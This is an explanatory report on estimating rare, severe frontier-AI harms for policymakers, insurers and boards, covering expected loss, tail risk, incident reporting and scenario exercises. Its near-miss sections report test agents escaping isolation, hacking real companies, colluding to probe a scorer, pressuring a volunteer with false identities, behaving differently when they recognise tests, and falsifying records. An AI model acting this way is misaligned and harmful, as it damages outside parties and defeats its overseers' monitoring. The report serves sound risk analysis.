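# How policymakers, insurers and boards weigh rare but severe harms from frontier AI

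## What makes a rare, severe AI harm hard to weigh

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that developers build on them. An agent plans a task, uses software tools and carries out the steps with little human involvement. Because the frontier moves as the technology improves, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a survey from an international body based in Beijing, defines frontier AI by capability rather than by a fixed model size or amount of computing power.

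Most recorded harm from AI so far has taken familiar forms, such as fraud, false content and software that breaks things. Frontier systems might also contribute to disasters that kill many people or cost billions of dollars. Such a disaster is probably unlikely in any given year, and policymakers, insurers and company boards have almost no record of past ones to reason from. They must still decide how much to spend on preventing one, preparing for it and covering the losses.

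### The harms at issue

One worry is that a model could help someone without the necessary skill make a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts. The direct evidence is mixed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices on laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. Access to language models did not significantly raise the number who completed the tasks, though it helped a little with intermediate steps. On computer-based work, novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, according to a study cited in *Artificial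 intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. The laboratory trial is only partly reassuring, because it tested models from mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026, and because it measured novices as a group, when a severe event needs only one person to succeed.

The evidence on cyber attacks is stronger. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the model and shipped 423 security fixes that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Mozilla used the model for defence, but an attacker with the same capability could target critical infrastructure.

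Agents may also act outside their operators' control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for the extreme case, in which nobody controls the system and there is no clear way to regain control. Based on evidence from before December 2025, the report judged current systems incapable of this. In the summer of 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached and affected real outside systems. These incidents fall far short of a permanent loss of control, but they make the report's judgement look out of date.

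The remaining harm, a failure that spreads across many products at once, can occur without an attacker or a disobedient agent. According to figures used by Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a flaw in one model can reach every product that depends on it. In a mild case in 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later because the model had begun to reinforce some users' delusions. Most application developers keep a second provider in reserve, which helps with outages but much less with a weakness that all the leading models share. The World Internet Conference singles out banks because a disruption at one of the few suppliers of chips, cloud services or models could hit many financial institutions on the same day.

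### Who has to decide, and what

Governments decide what rules to impose on developers and how much to spend on preparing for failure. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but the harm may occur before governments have conclusive data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments also have a financial stake that they cannot decline, because after a disaster the public will expect them to provide emergency relief and rescue vital industries, whatever ministers promised beforehand.

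In underwriting, an insurer decides whether to take on a risk, at what price, and up to what amount. It can also refuse part of a risk through an exclusion, which is policy wording that removes one kind of loss from cover.

The board of an AI company decides whether to release a model, delay it or stop. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sets out the procedure that safety standards from older industries describe for such decisions. The company fixes in advance how much risk it will accept, then estimates the product's risk and compares the two. If the estimate is too high, it adds safeguards and estimates again, and it releases the product only when the risk is acceptable. This procedure requires an estimate good enough to compare with the limit. It also leaves out the pressure that competition puts on a company to release sooner, when the losses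 from delay are visible every week but the benefit of preventing a disaster is not.

### Expected loss and the tail

The probability of an event is its chance of happening within a stated period, usually a year. Its severity is the amount of harm if it does happen, in money, deaths or some other unit. Safety standards express the level of risk as some combination of the two, and the commonest combination is the product, which gives the expected loss:

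expected loss per year = probability per year × loss if the event happens

Where an event can recur, insurers use a slightly richer model. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard paper on estimating AI catastrophes, starts from the simplest version, in which events arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year and each causes a loss Z that varies between events. The expected loss per year is λ times the average of Z, so an analyst needs to know both how often the event happens and how bad it is when it does.

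Expected loss is a sensible guide for small, frequent harms but a poor one for large, rare harms. A 1-in-10 chance each year of losing $100 million and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $100 billion both have an expected loss of $10 million a year. But the standard deviation, a common measure of how far results stray from their average, is $30 million a year for the first risk and about $1 billion for the second. An insurer with $1 billion of capital can absorb the $100 million loss, which takes a tenth of its capital and can be rebuilt from income in good years, but the $100 billion loss is a hundred times its capital.

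Tail risk is the chance of losses far larger than the usual ones, and even the rules that insurers follow can miss it. Regulators typically require an insurer to hold enough capital to cover a once-in-200-years loss. Taken alone, the $100 million risk would require $100 million of capital, but the $100 billion risk would require none, because a once-in-10,000-years event lies beyond the 200-year cut-off. An alternative measure, conditional value at risk, averages the losses across the worst years. Over the worst 0.5% of years, that average is $100 million for the frequent loss and $2 billion for the rare one.

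The insurer also cannot lose more than the $1 billion it has, so its own expected payment on the $100 billion risk is $100,000 a year. Victims, other businesses and the state bear the other $9.9 million of expected loss. A risk can therefore look much less expensive to the company that carries it than to a government, which has to count the whole loss.

### How insurance divides a loss

Insurers have standard tools for keeping a single loss within bounds:

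- The premium is the price the policyholder pays in advance for cover.
- The limit is the most the insurer will pay under the policy.
- The retention is the first part of a loss, which the policyholder bears before the insurer pays anything.
- Reinsurance is insurance that insurers themselves buy, to pass part of their risk to another company.

Suppose an AI company has a policy with a $5 million retention and a $50 million limit, and causes $200 million of damage. The company pays the first $5 million, the insurer pays the next $50 million, and the company owes the remaining $145 million. If the insurer has reinsurance for everything above $20 million on this policy, the reinsurer pays $30 million of the insurer's $50 million.

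A limit protects the insurer against one very large claim but not against a great many claims at once. Suppose 1,000 policyholders each have a 1-in-100 yearly chance of losing $1 million. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and in roughly 19 years out of 20 the bill will fall between $4 million and $16 million. Now suppose that all 1,000 rely on the same AI model and that only a fault in that model can cause a loss. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but on average 99 years in 100 will bring no claims and one will bring a bill of $1 billion, which is all the capital of the insurer in the earlier example. Losses that strike many policyholders from one cause are called correlated losses, and insurers call their build-up accumulation. Selling more policies makes an insurer safer when losses are independent, but when they are correlated,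 each new policy adds to the same bill.

Trout and colleagues see signs that AI losses are moving in this direction. From 2023 to 2025, their index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80%. Over a similar period, the worst individual cases became more serious, from a chatbot's invented refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. They acknowledge that the public data behind the fall in the ratio are noisy, and the lead author works for a company that insures AI agents. Still, a technology can become safer in ordinary use while its worst incidents become more severe, and an average over all incidents will mostly reflect the ordinary ones.

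### How large is large

Insurers roughly scale disasters by capacity, the total amount they are willing to put at stake on a kind of risk. A catastrophe begins at hundreds of millions of dollars. Losses in the low tens of billions strain private capacity without exceeding it. Losses above about $50 billion are what Trout and colleagues call societal-scale risks, which private markets can hardly insure.

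Past events give a sense of these sizes. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and Trout and colleagues put the American losses at tens of billions of dollars. They estimate American losses of roughly $150 billion in 2026 money from the attacks of 11 September 2001, and about $20 trillion from COVID-19. The thresholds are rules of thumb, and the terms can mislead anyone who reads across fields. Writers on AI policy often say "catastrophic" where an insurer would say "societal-scale", and laws set their own thresholds.

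The size of a loss also depends on whose losses are counted. Of the $150 billion in losses from the 2001 attacks, destroyed property accounts for about $42 billion and the lives lost for $14 billion. Most of the rest came from people and businesses changing their behavior out of fear. An AI disaster with some $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years, by analogy with severe cyber scenarios. That is an extrapolation and the exact figure is unreliable, but the gap between direct and total damage is real. An insurer counts the claims under its policies, a board counts what its company may have to pay, and only a government has reason to count the wider economic slump.

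### Known odds, unknown odds and unknown events

The calculations so far assume that the odds are known. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. When a business knows the odds and has many cases, it can treat its losses as a regular cost, like rent. Losses from minor chatbot errors may be becoming a cost of this kind. They are small and countable, as when Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had made up.

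Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them. For example, engineers can say what would fail in an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, but nobody has a defensible estimate of how often to expect one. Carpenter and colleagues contrast this with medicine. A regulator who fears that a new drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does. The regulator can use trials on patients to estimate how often the drug causes it, but a society cannot run trials of grid failure.

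*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are or how to value the results. Carpenter and colleagues stress its most awkward form, in which the list of outcomes is itself incomplete. They sort events into those that people have observed, those imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Because probabilities across all outcomes must add up to one, an analyst who cannot name some of the outcomes does not know how much probability to set aside for them. Failures that arise when millions of AI agents from different companies interact probably belong partly in the third group. Trout and colleagues think it is too early to guess how frequent or severe these failures will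 be, and expect accidents of kinds that no one foresaw.

A single AI harm can involve several kinds of uncertainty. Insurers have modelled outages at cloud companies for years, so they have some basis for estimating how often an AI provider will go offline. They have much less basis for estimating the risk from a hidden flaw in the model itself, and none for a consequence nobody has thought of.

An analyst can still write down a number, and an insurer or a board often needs one, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that a score compresses the uncertainty behind it and looks more precise than it is. Suppose specialists place the yearly chance of the $100 billion loss anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The expected loss then ranges from $1 million to $100 million a year, and a premium based on it would vary just as widely. Experience will not narrow the range soon, because fifty years without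 the disaster would be about 95% likely if the highest estimate were right and 99.95% likely if the lowest were.

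## Estimating a danger that has left no loss record

A motor insurer can soon check its estimates because some of its customers crash every day. Suppose it covers 100,000 cars for a year and pays 5,000 claims totaling $20 million. The claim frequency is 5% per car per year, and the average severity is $4,000. The expected loss is therefore $200 per car, to which the insurer adds its expenses and a margin to set the premium. For very large claims, it fits a curve to the sizes of past claims and extends it beyond the largest. Insurers call the 100,000 car-years the exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for a loss. Without that figure, the insurer could not tell whether 5,000 claims was a high or low number for the fleet.

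Drug regulators count harms in a similar way, but Carpenter and colleagues point out that medicine took more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems needed to compare one hospital's case of liver damage with another's.

### Why the usual method fails

With no catastrophe on record, an analyst of frontier AI has no events to count and no losses to measure. Records of smaller harms might fill part of the gap, but they go out of date quickly because developers replace their leading models within months, and the replacements can behave very differently. In a simulated hacking exercise that Anthropic ran in 2026, its model Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Data on the older model would have overstated the danger from its successors, and the rate could rise again with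 the next model.

Users also change, and what a model can do depends on the prompts, tools and other software they combine with it. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list how people could misuse their systems. Insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for or whether the promised safeguards exist, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In the paper's assessment, loss frequency is one of the standard insurability criteria that generative AI fails outright.

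Companies have little reason to volunteer the missing information, since an admission may invite a lawsuit. Lawsuits are public, and CSIS cites a count in which American cases over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But that count isn't adjusted for usage, which also grew enormously over those years, and a lawsuit may concern copyright rather than injury.

### What a clean record can prove

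No AI catastrophe has occurred in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A short calculation shows how much evidence this record provides.

If the chance of a catastrophe is p in every year, and the years are independent, the chance of n clean years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

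upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For four years, 0.05^(1/4) is about 0.47, so the bound is about 53%.

| Clean years | 95% upper bound on the yearly chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 600 | 0.5% |

If the yearly chance were 53%, four clean years would still happen one time in twenty, so the figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate of the danger. Few people think the true chance is anywhere near that high, but they rely on other evidence, such as what present models can do. The clean record alone excludes very little. It would take about 600 clean years to show that the yearly chance is below 1 in 200, the usual cut-off for insurers' capital, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000.

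Even these bounds are too generous, because they assume that the chance of a catastrophe stays the same from year to year. If it instead doubled each year as models improved, from 1% in the first year to 8% in the fourth, four years without a catastrophe would still be 86% likely, and the chance in the fifth year would be 16%. The years are also not independent, since successive models may inherit the same hidden flaw. The calculation also assumes that people would recognise a catastrophe as caused by AI, which is doubtful if, say, cyber attackers used a model in private.

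Although AI systems run very often, counting runs instead of years does little to narrow the estimate. A developer with 100,000 test runs and no disaster can put the chance per run below about 1 in 33,000. But if customers then make a billion runs a year, that bound still allows up to 30,000 disasters annually. It would take a billion runs without a disaster to lower the bound to three a year, and one disaster-free year gives the same bound without counting runs.

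### From small losses to large ones

Smaller AI losses have occurred, and they vary enormously. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812, including interest and fees, over a refund policy its chatbot had invented. The following year Anthropic agreed to pay US$1.5 billion, roughly two and a half million times as much, to settle authors' claims that it had copied pirated books.

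An insurer might try to fit a curve through such cases and extend it, as it would with motor claims. For large losses, a common choice is a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds a size x falls in proportion to 1/x^α. The exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare. A $100 billion loss is 100,000 times as large as a $1 million loss. If α is 1, one in 100,000 losses of at least $1 million will reach $100 billion. If α is 0.7, about one in 3,200 will, and if it is 1.3, about one in 3.2 million. A handful of public cases is too few to distinguish between these exponents, so the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

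The curve also assumes that large losses arise in the same way as small ones. This is sometimes true. Anthropic's settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, a very large bill that came from repeating one practice many times. A chatbot that gives the same wrong advice to a million customers could produce a similar loss, and records of single errors would help an insurer price it. Those records would not help with a biological attack or a failed power grid, where the harm arises differently. Carpenter and colleagues call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". An analyst who did this with records of copyright suits and refund disputes would give the worst events a probability of zero.

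### Near misses in 2026

Because disasters are rare, safety investigators in other industries study near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Frontier AI had several in 2026, when models being tested for hacking skills entered the systems of real organisations.

The largest incident began in July at OpenAI, which had launched tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, then compromised parts of the company's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an outside evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages when they should have had no contact, and that about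 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been looking for clues to how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report also lists earlier warning signs, including unexpected communication between agents in May.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own files. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that 6 of 141,006 test runs had ended in unauthorised access, affecting three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the access. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

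Meta and Google then acknowledged incidents of their own. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, an outside testing company, for giving a model internet access. The model then exploited a weakness in another company's service. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google said the model stopped once it determined that the companies were real.

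In late July the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Two more developers have since disclosed incidents, but these are weaker evidence of a pattern than they seem. Irregular also built the tests behind Anthropic's incidents, and its spokesperson told Reuters that Meta's case was the same environment problem, so three developers' incidents trace largely to one supplier. They are good evidence that a single mistake can affect several companies at once, but they are of little use for estimating how often such mistakes happen.

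The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, had a separate incident in which the total number of runs is known, so a rate can be calculated. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models in July. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it judged that several cases had come close to causing it.

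#### What the counts show about frequency

AISI's ten runs in 122 are a rate of about 1 in 12. Anthropic's first count gives a rate of 1 in 23,500, and its seven affected runs among 481 million transcripts give about 1 in 69 million. These figures differ so much because they measure different things. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no legitimate solution. Anthropic's wide scan included many transcripts unrelated to hacking. None of the three figures is the rate for an ordinary customer, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside tests.

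The rates behind the AISI average also differ widely between models. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs, out of 43 with that model, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, out of 35. The remaining five models had none in 44 runs, but if AISI divided those runs evenly, each model had only about nine. By the earlier formula, nine clean runs are compatible with a rate as high as 28%.

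The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind. OpenAI reports that its model used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. A standard margin of error for the rate of 10 in 122 would therefore be too narrow.

The incidents show that such behaviour is possible and that the earlier lack of reported incidents was weak evidence of safety. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident, and might not have looked for it without OpenAI's disclosure.

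#### What they leave unknown about damage

The developers' accounts describe what the models reached in far more detail than the resulting losses. In Anthropic's most serious case, the model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, 15 real systems installed a malicious package during the hour or so that it was available. Google said that its incidents caused no damage. It is less clear whether Meta's did. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said that the model changed the victim's internal systems. The only large sum made public is the $100 million worth of computing resources that Hugging Face's chief executive requested from OpenAI, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. The resources were meant for building defences, so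 their value does not measure the loss.

To estimate the chance of a catastrophe from near misses, an analyst also needs to know what share of near misses would turn into one. With ten near misses a year, the yearly chance of catastrophe is about 1% if that share is 1 in 1,000, and about 0.01% if it is 1 in 100,000. Nobody has data on the share. Even if the 2026 incidents counted as ten independent near misses, the absence of a catastrophe among them would only put the share below 26%.

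Unlike aircraft investigators, people who investigate AI incidents can rerun a near miss. One of Anthropic's research models broke into a company's systems and stopped when it identified them as real. Anthropic then restarted the model from various points in the transcript, and in most reruns the model continued the attack. The harmless ending may well have been luck, which a database of outcomes alone would not show.

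### When a model recognises a test

Reruns and other tests are useful only if a model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. Models can detect signs that they are being tested and may then act differently, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs it takes to be real and 0.1% of runs it takes to be tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the measured rate will be 0.19%, less than a fifth of the true rate. More runs would make the measurement more precise but would not correct this underestimate.

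The 2026 incidents suggest that a model can also mistake real systems for a simulation. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in one despite mounting evidence that it was not. In July the company largely accepted this mistake as the explanation, but its later assessment concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task. When researchers edited the transcript to make the real setting clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model that treats real systems as simulated may do more damage than one that identifies them correctly.

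Newer Claude models took harmful actions in Anthropic's replicas only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. They might behave better in a real network, or they might wrongly conclude that it was simulated too. Anthropic is cautious about generalising in either direction, and admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Because a test result could overstate or understate the real-world rate, an underwriter or regulator cannot estimate that rate just by multiplying the result by a safety factor.

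### Building a better record

Public databases of AI incidents rely mainly on the press, so they have the same gaps as press coverage. The OECD's monitor has two entries for the Meta case. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions changes to the victim's systems, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred. Anyone counting entries would find two incidents with contradictory severities. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* handles the case better by grouping three reports under a single incident and noting that Meta had not confirmed the fuller account.

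Developers choose when to disclose incidents. Irregular told the affected labs about the problem in late July, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, but Google did not confirm its May incidents until 18 September. Three days after OpenAI's first announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had promised more details without giving a date, and those details came a month later.

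#### Confidential reporting

Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of errors and close calls from pilots, air traffic controllers and others in American aviation. It removes identifying details before sharing the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report unintentional violations. In a paper published after June 2026, CSIS proposed an AI incident database on this model at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. CSIS considers the database the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one on which the others depend.

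The case for confidentiality is that people report small failures, and explain them honestly, when a report will not be used against them. METR's experience with OpenAI supports this. Its investigators knew that harsh findings might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and they acknowledge that this affected their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. But voluntary reports are much better for learning why failures happen than how often. NASA warns that its reports cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people did not report it.

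#### Mandatory reporting

A legal duty to report incidents should produce a more complete count of the events it covers. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that include such a duty. California's has applied since January 2026 and normally allows 15 days to report. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

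Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, is stricter. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The reporting duty is not yet in force. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* dates incident reporting from the start of 2028.

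Even then, many near misses could fall outside it. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, a law firm's summary, lists two triggers: actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception, outside a controlled test, to evade its developer's control in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. All the 2026 incidents above began inside tests, and lawyers could dispute whether a test that has leaked onto the internet is still controlled. The 72 hours also begin when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so they may never begin for a company that never searches its transcripts.

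Mandatory reporting therefore suits severe events, because a company should not be free to conceal them. Near misses are far more numerous and are better reported confidentially. The two systems can coexist. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the Illinois law itself creates confidential channels for employees with safety concerns.

Neither kind of report yields a frequency without a measure of exposure. Aviation regulators know how many flights took off, but there is no comparable public figure for agent runs, let alone for runs with internet access or with safeguards switched off. Developers could supply one. Anthropic's wide search used an automated scan to narrow 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which a model then reviewed. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to have similar access, including permission to scan training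 data for earlier cases of the same behaviour. Access alone may not be enough. In METR's own inquiry, the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified parts of the record.

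## Scenario exercises that put a cost on imagined disasters

Even a complete record of AI incidents would not include a disaster that has yet to happen. Insurers had much the same problem with terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because there had been too few large attacks to base prices on. The American government eventually began to devise hypothetical attacks and require insurers to estimate their losses from each.

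### How the terrorism data call works

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created in 2002, commercial insurers must offer cover for terrorism and the government shares very large losses. The Treasury collects data from the insurers each year, and since 2017 this "data call" has included a hypothetical attack. It proceeds in five steps:

1. The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office writes the event, specifying the place, the method of attack, the numbers of dead and injured, and the extent of the damage.
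2. The Treasury publishes the event in its reporting forms and sets a deadline. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026), the official notice, appeared on 25 March and gave insurers until 15 May, with no extensions.
3. Each insurer works out which of its policies the event would affect and how much it would owe on them.
4. The insurer divides that amount between itself, its reinsurers and the government.
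5. A private data company collects the answers and passes them to the Treasury in pooled or anonymous form.

The third step works only if the event is specific. In the 2024 data call, the Treasury imagined a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time of day and the direction of the wind. An insurer could map the contaminated area and add up the buildings and workers it insured there.

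All but the smallest insurers must participate. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) estimates that at least 99.7% of larger domestic insurers, measured by premium, responded in 2026, along with at least 74.1% of small ones. The lower response rate among small insurers matters little for the hypothetical attack, because the Treasury does not ask them to estimate its cost.

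### What the 2026 exercise found

The Treasury's scenario for 2026 was a double attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe it in an essay that proposes a similar exercise for AI. Terrorists hijack a cargo plane loaded with fuel and explode it over several data centres. At about the same time, they use malware to attack a large cloud provider, whose customers wait up to a week for service to return.

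Insurers put their combined loss at about $14.6 billion. Property damage and injuries to workers accounted for about $1.6 billion, and cyber policies for nearly all the rest. The insurers would pay about $5.6 billion themselves, their reinsurers $4.1 billion and the government $4.8 billion. The previous year's event, in Newark, New Jersey, totaled about $1.5 billion.

The answers also showed that market share was a poor guide to which insurers would bear the loss. Captive insurers, which companies set up to cover their own risks, collect about 5% of the premiums in the programme but would bear about a third of the Ashburn loss. The larger domestic insurers collect 78% of the premiums and would bear less than a third.

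These totals cover only insured losses and omit most liability claims. The U.S. Department of the Treasury has asked about liability just once, in 2020, because insurers cannot reasonably predict who would sue whom after an attack by a third party. Liability claims made up an estimated 12% of losses from the 2001 attacks. The share could be much larger in an AI disaster, since the victims would probably have a developer to sue. The estimates are also hard to check, because the Treasury compares the premiums insurers report with their filings to state regulators, but no filings exist for imagined losses.

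A more basic limitation is that the Treasury's data call asks insurers how large their losses from the attack would be, but not how likely the attack is. In another modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants released a large amount of radioactive material and losses exceeded $240 billion, but nobody can calculate an expected loss from that figure without a probability.

The Treasury studies frequency separately, using a simulation tool for cyber attacks. In one scenario, cyberterrorists break into a leading email provider and encrypt its customers' data. The Treasury ran 10,000 simulations of this scenario on a set of policies resembling those of 23 small insurers. The average loss was $20.5 million a year. The once-in-20-years loss was $51.6 million, and the once-in-1,000-years loss was over $1.7 billion, about five times what the insurers collect in cyber premiums each year. These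 frequencies depend heavily on the tool's assumptions because there are so few comparable attacks to learn from.

### Adding a probability: "Dark Speculation"

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose a version of the data call for frontier AI that would ask for both the probability and the cost of a disaster. A public or private agency writes a detailed story of an AI disaster, and a separate group of underwriters estimates both figures. The agency combines their answers with data on any real disasters, publishes the story and the revised estimate, and begins another story.

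Each story describes a chain of events in a specific setting, with human or machine actors. In one example, an attacker uses an AI model to help produce a toxic agent and spreads it in New York subway cars that carry 5,000 people. The most useful stories include at least one point where someone could have prevented the disaster. In the subway example, security agencies could check laboratories or warn passengers if a system flagged the attacker's request. A story can therefore help identify a safeguard even if its estimated probability is worthless.

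#### The model

The mathematics builds on the insurers' model of frequency and severity described earlier, which is called a compound Poisson process:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

- t is the length of the period, in years.
- N(t) is the number of disasters in that period. It is random, with an average of λt, where λ is the average number per year.
- Zᵢ is the loss from the i-th disaster. It is also random, with an average of ξ.
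- X(t) is the total loss over the period, which is zero if no disaster occurs.

"Poisson" means that events occur independently at a steady average rate, and "compound" means that the size of each loss is also random. The expected total loss is λ × t × ξ.

Each type of disaster has its own λ and ξ, and how to estimate them depends on whether the type is observed, imagined or unimagined. For observed types, an analyst can divide the number of events by the number of years to get λ and average the losses to get ξ. For imagined types, the underwriters supply both numbers. For unimagined types, no one can supply either. Writing a story about a new type of disaster moves it from unimagined to imagined, and it becomes observed if it then happens. The story lets an analyst count more of the danger without changing the danger itself.

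Carpenter and colleagues call the resulting figure the "process-knowable risk estimate". For one year, it is:

estimate = sum of λξ over observed types + sum of λξ over imagined types

They compare this with the estimate of an analyst who relies on history and notices only a share π (between 0 and 1) of the imagined risk. That estimate is too low by (1 − π) times the second sum. The analyst also underestimates how much losses can vary from year to year, which matters more to an insurer deciding how much capital to hold.

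#### An example with two scenarios

The numbers below are invented. Suppose a group of insurers has ten years of data on small AI outages, and its underwriters have estimated the cost of two imagined disasters.

| Type of event | Group | Average rate | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small AI outage | Observed | 1 in 2 years | $40 million | $20 million |
| Faulty update to a popular model halts many businesses | Imagined | 1 in 50 years | $2 billion | $40 million |
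| AI control failure blacks out a large region | Imagined | 1 in 1,000 years | $50 billion | $50 million |

The full estimate is $110 million a year. An analyst who used only the outage data would estimate $20 million, and one who also noticed half of the imagined risk would estimate $65 million.

The difference in variability is much greater. If every event costs exactly the average for its type, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is about $28 million for the outages alone and about $1.6 billion for all three types. The blackout accounts for nearly all of the increase, so the insurers' estimate of their worst years depends mainly on the least certain row of the table. If the underwriters had estimated one blackout every 100 years instead of every 1,000, the total expected loss would be $560 million.

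This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Carpenter and colleagues measure the historical analyst's shortfall against the underwriters' estimate, not against the true risk. They allow for errors in the underwriters' loss figures but assume that those errors average out to zero. If the errors run in one direction, the underwriters' estimates may be worse than the historical analyst's. Someone who ignores a danger entirely underestimates it by 100%, but an underwriter who puts it at three times its true size overestimates it by 200%. Such an error is easy to make when specialists disagree by a factor of 100. A government might still prefer the higher estimate if being unprepared would harm it more than preparing too much.

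### Why the writers do not set the odds

A common objection to such exercises is that a vivid story makes a disaster seem more likely than it is. Added detail should make a story seem less likely, because every step has to happen. If a story needs five steps, and each has an even chance of following from the last, the whole story has about a 3% chance of coming true. But readers who can picture every step may find the story more convincing than a vague warning.

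Carpenter and colleagues' answer is to keep the writers and the underwriters independent. The writers' job is to think of terrible events, and they can raise the expected loss just by making an event worse. Suppose they rewrote the example's blackout to cost $500 billion. At the same rate of 1 in 1,000 years, the expected loss would rise from $50 million to $500 million a year. The underwriters would have to lower the rate to 1 in 10,000 years to keep the expected loss at $50 million, and they might be reluctant to do that if they had invented the story themselves.

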